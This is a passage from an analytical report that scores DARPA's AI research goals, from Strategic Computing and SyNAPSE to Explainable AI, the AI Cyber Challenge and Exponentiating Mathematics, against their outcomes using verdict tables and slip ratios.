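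The usual explanation is that DARPA found the program too ambitious. The 2009 blog post repeats this from Wikipedia, which attributed it only to unnamed reports. The program manager, David Gunning, confirmed the decision to Coughlin without giving a reason, and a DARPA spokeswoman cited "changing priorities". She added that the agency reviewed its programs every 18 months based on resources and technical progress.

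It is unclear from the evidence why DARPA stopped. A general shortage of money is an unlikely cause, since DARPA was cutting only $300,000 from its cognitive programs for fiscal year 2008. Difficulty measuring progress may have contributed, as Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist on one of the teams, conceded that progress would have been hard to gauge. The goal counts as a miss because nobody reached it, although the researchers never got the chance to try.

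### Teaching a machine like a person

DARPA tried a more limited kind of general learning in Bootstrapped Learning, which began in 2007. The program aimed to build an "electronic student" that people could teach without knowing how to program. A teacher could explain something, demonstrate it or correct the student's attempts, and each lesson would build on earlier ones. For example, a student learning to operate a surveillance drone might first learn to tell when a truck had stopped, then use that idea in a lesson on following trucks.

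In the experiments, another program usually played the teacher, so that the researchers could repeat the same lesson exactly. SRI led the work on the student, which combined several learning methods. The subjects included robot soccer, drone surveillance and finding faults on a spacecraft. DARPA also planned tests on subjects the developers had not seen, to stop them from building the answers into the student.

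The researchers showed that the student could learn particular procedures in simulation. However, the lessons used a formal language with precise meanings, so the student did not have to understand ordinary speech or guess what a careless teacher had left out. People regularly do both when they learn from each other. The result counts as partial, and this rating is provisional because the main evidence comes from the developers.

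### The targets for a brain-like computer

SyNAPSE (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics), which ran from 2008 to 2014, had much clearer numbers. DARPA wanted neuromorphic hardware, which is modeled on nerve cells, to approach a brain's abilities at closer to a brain's size and power use. It spent more than $100 million, mostly on teams led by IBM and HRL Laboratories.

A *neuron* is a nerve cell, and a *synapse* is a connection through which one neuron affects another. The plan increased the number of both in stages:

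| Stage | Target |
|---|---|
| Components | Synapses that use less than a trillionth of a joule per signal and could fit 10 billion to a square centimeter |
| Chip design | A manufacturing process for 1 million neurons and 10 billion synapses per square centimeter |
| Single chip | About 1 million neurons, with "mouse" level performance in a simulated world |
| Several chips | About 100 million neurons, controlling a robot at "cat" level |
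| Final aim | 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, using 1 kilowatt and filling less than 2 liters |

The last two targets differ by a factor of 100, and DARPA expected only a design for the largest system within the program itself.

### How a spiking chip works

In an ordinary computer, the processor keeps fetching numbers from a separate memory, which takes a lot of energy. A spiking chip keeps each neuron's data next to the circuits that use it, and most of those circuits do nothing until a signal arrives. IBM's TrueNorth, which its designers described in *Science* in August 2014, repeats these steps a thousand times a second:

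1. Each neuron has a stored number, called its potential, which starts low.
2. When a neuron elsewhere fires, it sends a brief signal, or *spike*, to the neurons it connects to.
3. Each receiving neuron adds the strength, or *weight*, of that connection to its potential. The weight can be negative.
4. The neuron subtracts a small fixed amount, called the leak, so old signals gradually lose their effect.
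5. If the potential has reached a threshold, the neuron fires a spike of its own and resets.

In symbols, each step changes the potential V as follows:

V(new) = V(old) + Σ wᵢsᵢ − λ

Here sᵢ is 1 if input i has just fired and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the weight of that input, and λ is the leak. If a neuron has a threshold of 10, a potential of 6 and a leak of 1, two incoming spikes of weight 3 raise its potential to 11, so it fires.

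A single neuron does very little. Engineers choose the connections and weights so that certain neurons fire when the camera picture contains a car or a pedestrian, which is how the chip can recognize them.

### TrueNorth against the targets

TrueNorth had 4,096 small processing cores, each with 256 neurons. It picked out people, bicycles and vehicles in video while using about 63 milliwatts, roughly a thousandth of what a typical desktop processor uses.

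| Measure | Target | TrueNorth |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons on one chip | About 1 million | About 1 million |
| Synapses per neuron | About 10,000 | 256 |
| Synapses per square centimeter | 10 billion | About 60 million |
| Energy per synaptic signal | Under 1 picojoule | About 26 picojoules |
| Learning on the chip | Yes | No |

IBM's TrueNorth chip met the best-known target, one million neurons, but had about 160 times fewer synapses per square centimeter than DARPA wanted. Ten thousand of these chips would have 10 billion neurons and use only about 700 watts, but they would have less than 3 percent of the 100 trillion synapses in DARPA's final aim. Reaching that number would take about 390,000 chips and 27 kilowatts, not counting the equipment to connect them.

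TrueNorth's inability to learn is a bigger departure from the plan, since "adaptive" and "plastic" in the program's name refer to synapses that change with experience. Engineers had to work out its weights on ordinary computers and then load them onto the chip. HRL's chip could learn by itself, but it had only 576 neurons. In 2014 it flew on a small drone and learned to tell one room from another.

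IBM later connected 64 TrueNorth chips for the Air Force, giving 64 million neurons. Intel reached 100 million in 2020 with a separate design. DARPA expected SyNAPSE to last until about 2016, so reaching the neuron count for the "cat" stage took 12 years instead of 8, a slip ratio of 1.5. But Intel's machine did not control a robot with a cat's abilities. In 2025, Zhejiang University in China announced a system with about 2 billion neurons, a fifth of SyNAPSE's final goal.

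### The quarrel over the cat

The "cat" label had already caused trouble in November 2009. Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's SyNAPSE team, announced a simulation with 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cerebral cortex has. It used a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and ran hundreds of times slower than a real brain.

Henry Markram, who led a rival brain simulation project in Switzerland, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer calling the announcement a hoax. He objected that IBM had treated each neuron as a single point, leaving out its branches and most of its chemistry, and that such a network was nowhere near as complex as even an ant's brain.

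Markram had an interest in the dispute, since his own project was modeling individual neurons in far more detail. Modha's paper claimed only to match the scale of a cat's cortex, and its neuron count was correct. But many headlines reported that IBM had simulated a cat's brain, and Markram was right that it had not. The simulation could not see, hunt or do anything else that a cat does. More biological detail would not by itself have produced a cat's behavior, because nobody knew which connections were needed.

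### Verdicts, and goals that nobody could score

| Goal | Verdict | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|
| PAL: learning that improves a user's work | Hit | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 |
| PAL: a general office assistant by 2008 | Miss | About 22 ÷ 5 = 4.4 |
| BICA: a two-year-old's abilities by about 2012 | Miss | At least 21 ÷ 7 = 3.0 |
| Bootstrapped Learning: a student that people can teach | Partial | No clear date |
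| SyNAPSE: a chip with 1 million neurons | Hit | No separate date |
| SyNAPSE: a robot at "cat" level by about 2016 | Miss | 1.5 for the number of neurons alone |
| SyNAPSE: 10 billion neurons within the size and power limits | Miss | At least 17 ÷ 8 = 2.1 |

The figure for the office assistant assumes that AI agents reached the goal in about 2025, when they could handle email, calendars and research with little help. The last ratio uses 2016 as the deadline, which is harsh on DARPA because it had promised only a design by then.

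Some of the broader goals do not appear in the table because no result could have settled them. PAL's mission was to "radically improve the way computers support humans", with systems that would "respond robustly to surprise". Its managers could call almost any useful program a success, even though critics could always find a surprise that it failed to handle. BICA's wording had the same weakness, since a model can "approach" human performance without getting close. Mueller's toddler tests would have fixed this, but nobody used them.

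### What large neural networks did later

Several of these goals have since become achievable through methods that none of the four programs planned. The Department of Defense's budget documents for fiscal year 2006 described cognitive systems that would combine "rich structured representations of their knowledge" with probabilities. SyNAPSE used neural networks but focused on brain-like hardware. The methods that succeeded used simpler artificial neurons, enormous amounts of data and chips designed for video games.

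In *A Protean Technology* (2018), Everett, a DARPA official, traces the change to powerful graphics chips that Nvidia released in 2009 and to labeled pictures from the internet. DARPA did not miss the change entirely, because in 2009 it started a separate program called Deep Learning, which supported work at Stanford and elsewhere.

As of 2026, a user can give a large language model instructions, examples and corrections in plain English, much as Bootstrapped Learning intended. The model can also plan a meeting, follow a written procedure and discuss its reasoning. It can name objects and describe events in a video, which covers much of the vision and language in BICA's tests, but not a toddler's manual skill.

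Two of the original goals, learning from daily use and running on little power, remain difficult. Most language models do not keep learning from use as CALO was meant to. They save notes about the user, but their weights stay the same until the company trains them again. DARPA took up this problem in 2017 with Lifelong Learning Machines. A human brain uses about 20 watts, while one of the Nvidia H100 chips that companies use to run large models can draw 700, and a large model usually needs several of them.

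## How have DARPA's AI goals fared since 2015?

By 2015, companies were spending far more on AI than DARPA was. The agency has reached some of its goals since then, most clearly in finding and repairing software flaws. Companies reached other goals first, using methods that DARPA had considered inadequate. Air Combat Evolution and RACER, its programs for dogfighting and off-road driving, had less competition because few companies had a commercial reason to work on either problem.

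### The AI Next campaign

In September 2018, DARPA (2018) announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion in new and existing programs. It described the first wave of AI as handwritten rules, as in expert systems, and the second as programs that find statistical patterns in large amounts of data. DARPA thought second-wave programs needed too much data, adapted badly to change and could not explain their results, so it wanted a third wave of machines that could reason about their situation. DARPA's director, Steven Walker, said that training a machine for every eventuality was "not only costly, but ultimately impossible".

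Two of the aims had time targets. AI would help the Defense Department vet people for security clearances in a week and approve a software system for use in one day. But DARPA wrote only that the work "may include" these, so they were closer to examples than commitments. DARPA's *AI Next*, the campaign's final web page, marks the campaign as complete and repeats both aims without the time targets.

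If the clearance target counts as a goal, it was missed, because top-secret clearances still typically took months in 2025. The goal of one-day approval is harder to judge, because some military software teams can now release updates without a new approval each time, but approving a new system usually takes much longer than a day.

AI Next had no overall test, so its programs need separate verdicts.

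### Explainable AI

DARPA's Explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, Gunning and Aha describe its goal as creating systems that users could understand and "appropriately" trust. A user with appropriate trust accepts a machine's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. A system that only made people more trusting would not meet this goal.

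The most accurate methods of the time were usually the hardest to understand. A decision tree, which asks a series of simple questions, is easy to follow but often less accurate than a large neural network. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, lists three ways in which the program tried to get both accuracy and clarity:

- **Deep explanation:** change a neural network so that it learns features people can recognize, or produces explanations along with its answers.
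- **Interpretable models:** use other learning methods whose structure is easier to follow.
- **Model induction:** experiment with a finished model from the outside and build a simpler one that behaves in roughly the same way.

For example, a researcher using the third approach might cover different parts of a photograph to see which ones change the model's answer.

DARPA's teams tested their explanations on about 12,700 people, 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. In one study, radiologists saw examples chosen to show how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. They could then predict the algorithm's answer better than whether the patient had the condition. This is good evidence that they understood the algorithm, but not that they would make better diagnoses with it.

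A study in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) came closer to DARPA's goal. The researchers compared how well people did a task alone, with an AI system, and with the system plus explanations. The explanations improved people's understanding of the AI and their joint performance with it. The researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement when people used the system without explanations.

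Across the program, people preferred systems that explained their decisions. But Turek, who managed the program, reported that explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them. They helped most when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse.

Researchers also found that people trusted a self-driving system more when they could give it advice as well as receive explanations. The advice also made the car safer, which makes the extra trust easier to justify.

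Some of the techniques improved the models themselves. One checked whether an image classifier was using the same kind of evidence as in training and corrected some of the classifier's mistakes, which raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on pictures of birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft.

Explainable AI partly succeeded. Its methods helped people in particular experiments but did not make advanced AI generally understandable. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university researchers published in June 2026, acknowledges that interpretability methods "do not currently scale" and often show only that a feature was associated with a decision, not that the feature caused it. It is a little unfair to judge the program by models far larger than any that existed when it ended, but even in 2021, nobody could reliably explain why the largest language models gave the answers they did.

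Language models can now explain their answers in plain English, which looks like what DARPA wanted. But a convincing explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, and it could make users trust the model too much.

### Lifelong Learning Machines

Lifelong Learning Machines, which began in 2017, aimed to build systems that could keep learning during use without losing what they had already learned. Neural networks are bad at this because the same weights store many different skills.

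A network with one weight, w, shows the problem. Suppose its error is (w − 2)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. Training on A sets w to 2, where the error on A is zero. Further training on B alone moves w to −1, which raises the error on A to nine. Nothing in the examples for B shows that the old value was useful. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning *catastrophic forgetting*.

One remedy is to add a penalty for moving away from the old value. The training program then minimizes:

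(w + 1)² + k(w − 2)²

Here k sets how strongly training protects performance on task A. If k is 1, the best value of w is 0.5, and the error is 2.25 on both tasks. With only one weight, reducing the error on one task from there raises it on the other. A real network has millions of weights, so training can protect the ones that matter most for A and use the rest for B. Other methods mix old examples into the new training or add new parts to the network.

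The program's evaluators, at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, used five main measures:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | How well does the system keep a skill while it learns others? |
| Forward transfer | Does an old task help with a new one? |
| Backward transfer | Does a new task improve performance on an old one? |
| Relative performance | How does the system compare with one trained on a single task? |
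| Sample efficiency | Does it learn faster than a system trained on a single task? |

Several measures are necessary because a system that learned nothing new would score perfectly on the measure of forgetting but still be useless.

In the final evaluations, five teams tested their systems in simulated settings, including driving and the video game StarCraft II. The systems kept and reused some of their skills, but their performance varied by task, and a gain on one measure could come with a loss on another. The goal was partly met, since the systems showed they could do this in small simulated worlds but not over long use outside them.

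DARPA still considers continual learning important. *AI Forge* argues that periodic retraining is often too slow for military use. It also asks researchers to make continual learning secure, because a system that learns from everything it encounters can also learn from false information planted by an enemy.

### Machine Common Sense

DARPA announced Machine Common Sense in 2018 with two goals. One was a system that understood objects, people and places as well as an 18-month-old child. The other was a system that could learn from the web and answer everyday questions about as well as an adult.

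The first goal resembled that of BICA, the canceled program that used a two-year-old as its standard, but this time the tests took place. David Gunning had been a manager of both programs. Psychologists often study babies by showing them something impossible and measuring whether they look at it longer. The program's evaluators adapted this method for machines. A system might watch a ball roll behind a screen, see the screen fall to reveal nothing, and then rate how plausible the scene was. In other tests, it had to act in a simulated room, for instance by finding a hidden object.

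The systems passed some of these tests, but none showed a toddler's range of understanding. In 2022, DARPA highlighted walking robots from the program that could adapt to rough ground and shifting loads. These results were useful but had more to do with balance than with common sense. The first goal was partly met, but this verdict is provisional because the evidence comes mainly from DARPA and its teams.

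Progress on everyday questions was much faster. In HellaSwag, a test that researchers developed with the program's support, the test-taker chooses which of four endings best continues a short description. When it appeared in 2019, people chose correctly about 95 percent of the time and the best models less than 48 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 also scored about 95 percent.

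DARPA had expected that researchers might need to build a special store of commonsense knowledge. OpenAI instead used a second-wave method, training a general language model on an enormous amount of text. The model learned a great deal of common sense without anyone listing the facts.

The capability DARPA asked for arrived roughly on time, mostly through work outside its program. Early language models made strange mistakes about simple physical situations, but by 2026 the best models could answer most everyday questions put in the user's own words. That is harder than choosing an ending on a multiple-choice test, where a score can exaggerate a model's understanding, particularly if some of the questions were in its training data.

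### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, had a clearer test. DARPA wanted fully automatic systems that could find and repair security flaws in real open-source software. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organizers planted flaws in widely used programs, most of them modeled on past mistakes but newly written so that an AI model could not rely on a memorized answer.

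The competition began with 42 teams, seven of which reached the final. Their systems had to work without human help for about 143 hours. A repair scored more than a discovery, and a late answer earned as little as half the points of an immediate one. The scoring therefore favored quick repairs that do not break the program, which are what software maintainers need most.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the final results, and the award slides by its program manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give the semifinal counts:

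| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first reported that the final had 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63, which raised the success rates. The teams patched 68 percent of the planted flaws, or about 80 percent of those they found.

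The improvement in one year is impressive, but the two rounds had different rules and budgets. In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found itself. This rule no longer applied in the final, and each team had much larger budgets of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The results are totals for all seven systems, so any one system would have found fewer flaws. Team Atlanta won with 393 points, while the last-placed team had fewer than 10.

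The 18 real flaws are the best evidence that the systems could be useful outside the competition, because nobody had planted them. The systems also produced 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java programs.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Carney's slides define this as the cost of one success, which could be a discovery, a patch, a correct assessment of a security report or a set of linked findings, so it is not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total during the final, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. The $8,300 figure is high because the seven teams often duplicated each other's work and were also looking for real flaws. Neither figure includes the cost of developing the systems or the $8.5 million that the top three teams won.

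DARPA met this goal in a demonstration. It then offered another $1.4 million to teams that added their technology to important software, and arranged for all seven systems to become open source. The demonstration does not establish whether maintainers will come to rely on these systems.

### Exponentiating Mathematics

In March 2025, DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* invited proposals for an AI collaborator that would speed up progress in mathematics "by orders of magnitude". Mathematicians usually divide a difficult proof into smaller results, called *lemmas*, and choosing useful ones takes experience. DARPA wanted AI to divide proofs into useful lemmas, prove them and explain the proofs in ordinary language.

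The test starts with an existing piece of mathematics, such as a published paper:

1. The evaluators remove one or more lemmas.
2. The system has to work out what is missing.
3. It writes the lemma in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean.
4. It proves the lemma.
5. It explains the proof in English.

By the end of the program, a system should succeed on 90 percent of the problems and take a hundredth of the time a graduate student would need. DARPA planned three years of work, with budgets starting in January 2026, so the goal is due around the end of 2028.

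DARPA's expMath program looked ambitious at the time. NYU, one of 13 teams in the first group, called it "one of the most ambitious bets in science". The program's web page, *expMath*, describes a "wide gap" between AI and research in pure mathematics. The Star's *Can AI quicken the pace of math discovery?* (2025) noted that language models sometimes stumbled over basic problems.

DARPA asked evaluators to draw test problems from three fields, each linked to a famous open question. It did not ask the teams to answer those questions. By the end of November 2026, AI had helped answer two of them:

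| Question | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes: can the equations of fluid flow break down? | OpenAI published a solution in September, and Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one in November |
| Riemann hypothesis: do the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers follow a certain pattern? | Alpöge proved it in November, using Anthropic's Claude |
| P versus NP: can a computer quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check? | Still open |

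Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the Riemann proof with several proof-checking programs the day after its release. Three days after the release, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which concerns calculations made up of additions and multiplications. Researchers had long treated it as a warm-up for P versus NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes both proofs.

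OpenAI had released the largest group of results, 372 in all, on 6 October. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are very hard even to approximate well. For these problems, finding an approximation slightly better than a standard method can guarantee is as hard as finding the exact solution.

### Was the mathematics goal too modest?

DARPA's test was too modest. It asked systems to supply a lemma missing from a paper, when the answer was already known and the rest of the paper contained clues to it. In 2026, about two years before DARPA's deadline, some systems could prove famous conjectures, which is much harder than a typical test problem because it requires a complete argument that nobody has found before.

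However, they do not prove that the numerical target has been met. DARPA asked for success on 90 percent of problems across many areas, and a list of successes does not show how often a system failed. OpenAI would need to publish its failed attempts too, or let DARPA's evaluators run the test.

The program's wider aim was harder to meet than its test. DARPA wrote in the solicitation that mathematics advances through "improved understanding, not mere technical correctness". The 2026 proofs did much better on correctness than on understanding. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 results. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without help from AI.

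The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was even less like an ordinary paper. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it had 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A computer can check all of them, but a mathematician cannot learn much by reading them.

Other work that November was closer to what DARPA had in mind. Three researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to find a faster way to solve a classic problem, connecting all the points in a network using links with the lowest total weight. The AI produced the main ideas, and the researchers checked, simplified and explained them. One might expect the opposite roles with an AI assistant, but people could understand the result.

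DARPA also seems to have underestimated the companies' methods. In its solicitation, it criticized AI developers for relying on "purely statistical approaches" and argued that progress would require a better understanding of abstraction. Yet Moshkovitz said that the Unique Games proof introduced a completely new kind of code, which is an abstraction, though a strange one. The companies' success shows that major results did not depend on DARPA's planned research on abstraction. It does not show that statistical learning alone was enough, because their systems also used proof checkers.

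The program cannot be judged until 2028. If its teams build systems that make AI proofs easier to understand, their work will be valuable even though the companies proved the famous theorems first.

### When someone else reaches the goal

Assessing a goal like this requires judging separately whether the capability existed by the date DARPA forecast and whether DARPA's program produced it.

If a company reaches one of DARPA's goals first, counting only DARPA's own results makes the agency's forecast look too optimistic. But counting everyone's results gives DARPA credit for work it had little to do with.

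| Goal | Did the capability arrive on time? | Verdict on the program |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | In part | Partial |
| Lifelong Learning Machines | In part | Partial |
| Machine Common Sense: an 18-month-old's understanding | In part | Partial |
| Machine Common Sense: everyday questions | Yes, by about 2023 | Partial; it helped create the tests, but companies built the models |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Yes | Hit, using companies' language models |
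| Exponentiating Mathematics | Probably early, but nobody has published the required test | Open |

If the November 2026 proofs count as reaching the mathematics target, it took about 1.7 years instead of 3.8, a slip ratio of 0.45. The original timeline would then have been far too pessimistic, but DARPA could hardly take credit for the success. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI for Math* (2026) announced one of the program's grants in April, only six months before OpenAI released its 372 results.

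The best way to assign credit is to ask what would have happened without DARPA. In mathematics, the companies would almost certainly have gone ahead. Credit for the AI Cyber Challenge is more evenly split. The teams depended on commercial models, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits, but DARPA supplied the test, the prizes and a reason to fix vulnerabilities as well as find them. Without the competition, similar systems would probably have appeared, though perhaps later and with less of the code made public.

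It can also make sense to end a program early if a company has already built what DARPA wanted, because continuing to fund a weaker version just to get a hit would waste money. A cancellation for this reason should count as a miss for the program, but not as evidence that the goal was too hard.

### Choosing goals that companies neglect

DARPA's newer strategy is to look for problems that companies have less reason to solve. AI Forge, which it runs with the National Science Foundation and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will give university researchers access to powerful models and computers. The organizers chose the program's topics with help from a January 2026 workshop, which eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies attended.

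*AI Forge* lists 15 challenges in three areas:

- **Interpretability:** working out why a model behaves as it does.
- **Control:** keeping a system within the limits its operators set.
- **Adversarial robustness:** making a system work even when someone is trying to deceive or corrupt it.

DARPA argues that military versions of these problems lack "immediate commercial payoff". For example, an agent that works with secret files must not pass information from one classification level to another. A company selling office software may never face such a strict requirement.

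The argument is weaker for some of the other challenges. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have researchers working on interpretability, and any company that sells AI agents needs to keep them under control. A company may again reach one of DARPA's goals first. This time that would be partly intended, because AI Forge also aims to attract company investment in these problems.

The challenges will be harder to score than a list of planted software flaws. Each has a "driving question", such as how to scale methods for finding the causes of a model's behavior, but no target error rate or deadline. Researchers can reasonably wait to set such targets until they understand a problem better. But DARPA plans to revise the guide every six months, so any assessment should use the June 2026 wording.

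## Do the results show a bias, and where does it come from?

Of the 50 DARPA goals in the table below, 46 have a verdict, and DARPA fully met 10 of those. Similar goals from the same program share a row. The "Kind" column shows whether each goal was a component target, a demonstration or a working capability. A dash means there is no clear date or ratio.

| Goal | Kind | Set | Due | Result | Verdict | Slip ratio |
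|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand speech, 1,000 words | Demonstration | 1971 | 1976 | Harpy met the main numbers | Hit | 1.0 |
| Recognize speech in a noisy cockpit (2 goals) | Component | 1983 | 1986, 1989 | Unsettled | Open | – |
| Recognize sentences, 1,000 words | Component | 1983 | 1988 | Sphinx, 1988 | Hit | 1.0 |
| Recognize sentences, 10,000 words | Component | 1983 | 1992 | Read speech only, 1994 | Partial | 1.2 |
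| Answer typed questions | Working | 1983 | 1986 | IRUS | Hit | 1.0 |
| Understand reports; discuss a plan (2 goals) | Working | 1983 | 1988, 1990 | Narrow subjects only | Partial | – |
| Understand streams of text for several users | Working | 1983 | 1993 | Not reached | Miss | 4.0 or more |
| Drive at 10 km/h on roads and 5 km/h off them (2 goals) | Demonstration | 1983 | 1985, 1987 | Both reached | Hit | 1.0 |
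| Avoid objects on a road | Demonstration | 1983 | 1986 | Reached in 1987 | Partial | 1.33 |
| Drive off-road at 10 km/h | Demonstration | 1983 | 1989 | Demo II, by 1996 | Partial | Up to 2.2 |
| Drive on roads at 80 km/h | Demonstration | 1983 | 1990 | ALVINN, 1991, road following only | Partial | 1.1 |
| Model simple terrain | Component | 1983 | 1986 | Found large objects | Partial | – |
| Recognize landmarks (2 goals) | Component | 1983 | 1988, 1990 | Not reached | Miss | – |
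| Scout 50 km of open country | Working | 1983 | 1992 | Not reached | Miss | At least 4.8 |
| Pilot's assistant: speech, faults, threats, replanning (4 goals) | Working | 1983 | 1993 | Mostly in simulators | Partial | – |
| Pilot's assistant: fly in a research aircraft | Demonstration | 1983 | 1993 | Helicopter, 1998 | Partial | At least 1.5 |
| Pilot's assistant: learn from its pilot | Working | 1983 | 1993 | Not reached | Miss | – |
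| Pilot's assistant: improve results in mock combat | Demonstration | 1983 | 1993 | No test | Miss | – |
| Battle management: questions, displays, comparing options (3 goals) | Working | 1983 | 1993 | FRESH and CASES did part | Partial | – |
| Battle management: enemy intentions, written plans, revising rules (3 goals) | Working | 1983 | 1993 | Not reached | Miss | – |
| General expert system, 30,000 rules | Component | 1983 | 1993 | Not reached | Miss | – |
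| 1 billion operations per second | Component | 1983 | 1986 | Different type of machine, 1988 | Partial | 1.7 |
| 1 trillion operations per second | Component | 1983 | 1990 or 1993 | Reached in 1996 | Partial | 1.3–1.9 |
| 1,000 processors in parallel | Component | 1983 | 1993 | Connection Machine, 1987 | Hit | 0.4 |
| Gallium arsenide production lines | Component | 1983 | – | Moved to another agency | Open | – |
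| PAL: learning that improves a user's work | Demonstration | 2003 | 2008 | RADAR, third year | Hit | 0.6 |
| PAL: general office assistant | Working | 2003 | 2008 | AI agents, about 2025 | Miss | 4.4 |
| BICA: a two-year-old's abilities | Working | 2005 | 2012 | Canceled | Miss | At least 3.0 |
| Bootstrapped Learning: a teachable student | Working | 2007 | – | Simulation only | Partial | – |
| SyNAPSE: chip with 1 million neurons | Component | 2008 | – | TrueNorth, 2014 | Hit | – |
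| SyNAPSE: robot at "cat" level | Working | 2008 | 2016 | Not reached | Miss | 1.5 for neurons alone |
| SyNAPSE: 10 billion neurons, 1 kilowatt | Component | 2008 | 2016 | Not reached | Miss | At least 2.1 |
| Explainable AI | Working | 2017 | 2021 | Helped in some experiments | Partial | – |
| Lifelong Learning Machines | Working | 2017 | – | Small simulated worlds | Partial | – |
| Machine Common Sense (2 goals) | Working | 2018 | – | Companies did best on questions | Partial | – |
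| Air Combat Evolution: full-size dogfights | Demonstration | 2021 | 2023–24 | September 2023 | Hit | 1.0 |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Demonstration | 2023 | 2025 | 68% of planted flaws patched | Hit | 1.0 |
| Exponentiating Mathematics | Demonstration | 2025 | 2028 | No published test yet | Open | – |

The table leaves out the desert races because DARPA offered a prize for them but did not promise that anyone would win it. It also leaves out Congress's goals for unmanned vehicles.

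| Kind of goal | Hit | Partial | Miss | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component target | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Demonstration | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Working capability | 1 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| All | 10 | 22 | 14 | 4 |

DARPA met 6 of the 11 demonstration goals that have a verdict, but only 1 of the 24 goals for working capabilities. Some goals could be classified differently. If the PAL experiment counted as a working capability, for example, the scores would be 5 of 10 and 2 of 25, which is still a large gap.

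DARPA also met distant goals much less often than near ones. In the 1983 plan, it met 4 of the 9 goals due by 1988 and only 1 of the 23 due later. Overall, it met 5 of 32, or 16 percent, while the record of ordinary technology forecasts would suggest about 40 percent.

The errors were mostly in one direction. General technology forecasts are too early about as often as they are too late, but ten of DARPA's goals have slip ratios above 1.3 and only two have ratios below 0.7. (This leaves out the trillion-operation computer, whose deadline is ambiguous.) If early and late results were equally likely and the goals were independent, the chance of two or fewer early results out of 12 would be:

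(1 + 12 + 66) ÷ 2¹² ≈ 0.02

Most of the goals come from the same plan, so they are not independent, and this figure overstates the strength of the evidence. Counting the mathematics program as early would raise the figure to about 0.05.

### Did DARPA inflate its goals to win funding?

Roland and Shiman conclude that the elaborate structure of Strategic Computing existed to sell the program and had little to do with how it ran day to day. The plan's numerical goals mostly did not grow as it got closer to Congress, though they should have if selling the program had also inflated them.

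Kahn's draft of May 1983 called for speech recognition with a 500-word vocabulary in very noisy places, and the final plan in October called for 200 words. The draft set a 1987 deadline for a 1,000-processor computer, which the final plan extended to the end of the program. Between September 1982 and October 1983, the number of AI research areas fell from 16 to 4. The comparison is a weak test because Cooper had already pressed Kahn to be more specific before the May draft.

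The military applications became much more prominent between May and October. Kahn had left most of the work on them to a second phase, but the final plan made them the reason for the rest of the research. Selling the program therefore seems to explain why DARPA promised complete systems by certain dates better than it explains the targets for individual parts. The vehicle's milestones are an exception, since Clinton Kelly deliberately raised them.

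### Planning from the inside

People planning a project tend to think through the steps ahead of them and neglect how long similar projects took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the *planning fallacy* in a 1977 report that DARPA had paid for. They recommended starting with a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases, and adjusting the estimate from there. DARPA's planners had some cases to learn from in 1983. For example, writing MYCIN's rules had been slow, which suggested that any system needing 30,000 rules would be hard to build quickly.

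Pentagon programs outside AI also have optimistic schedules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programs every year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and it describes their persistent delays as a sign of "overly optimistic time frames". Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered a five-year fast track with technologies that were not ready. Much like these programs, Strategic Computing's applications began before the technologies they needed were ready.

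The planning fallacy and selling both predict late results, so DARPA's delays alone cannot show which caused them, and the same person can easily do both. In 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and two colleagues found that almost nine in ten of 258 transport projects had cost more than forecast. They thought deliberate understatement of costs explained this better than honest error.

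### Why whole systems failed more often than their parts

A working system needs all of its essential parts. If it has five, each with a 0.7 chance of success, and the parts are independent, the chance that all five succeed is:

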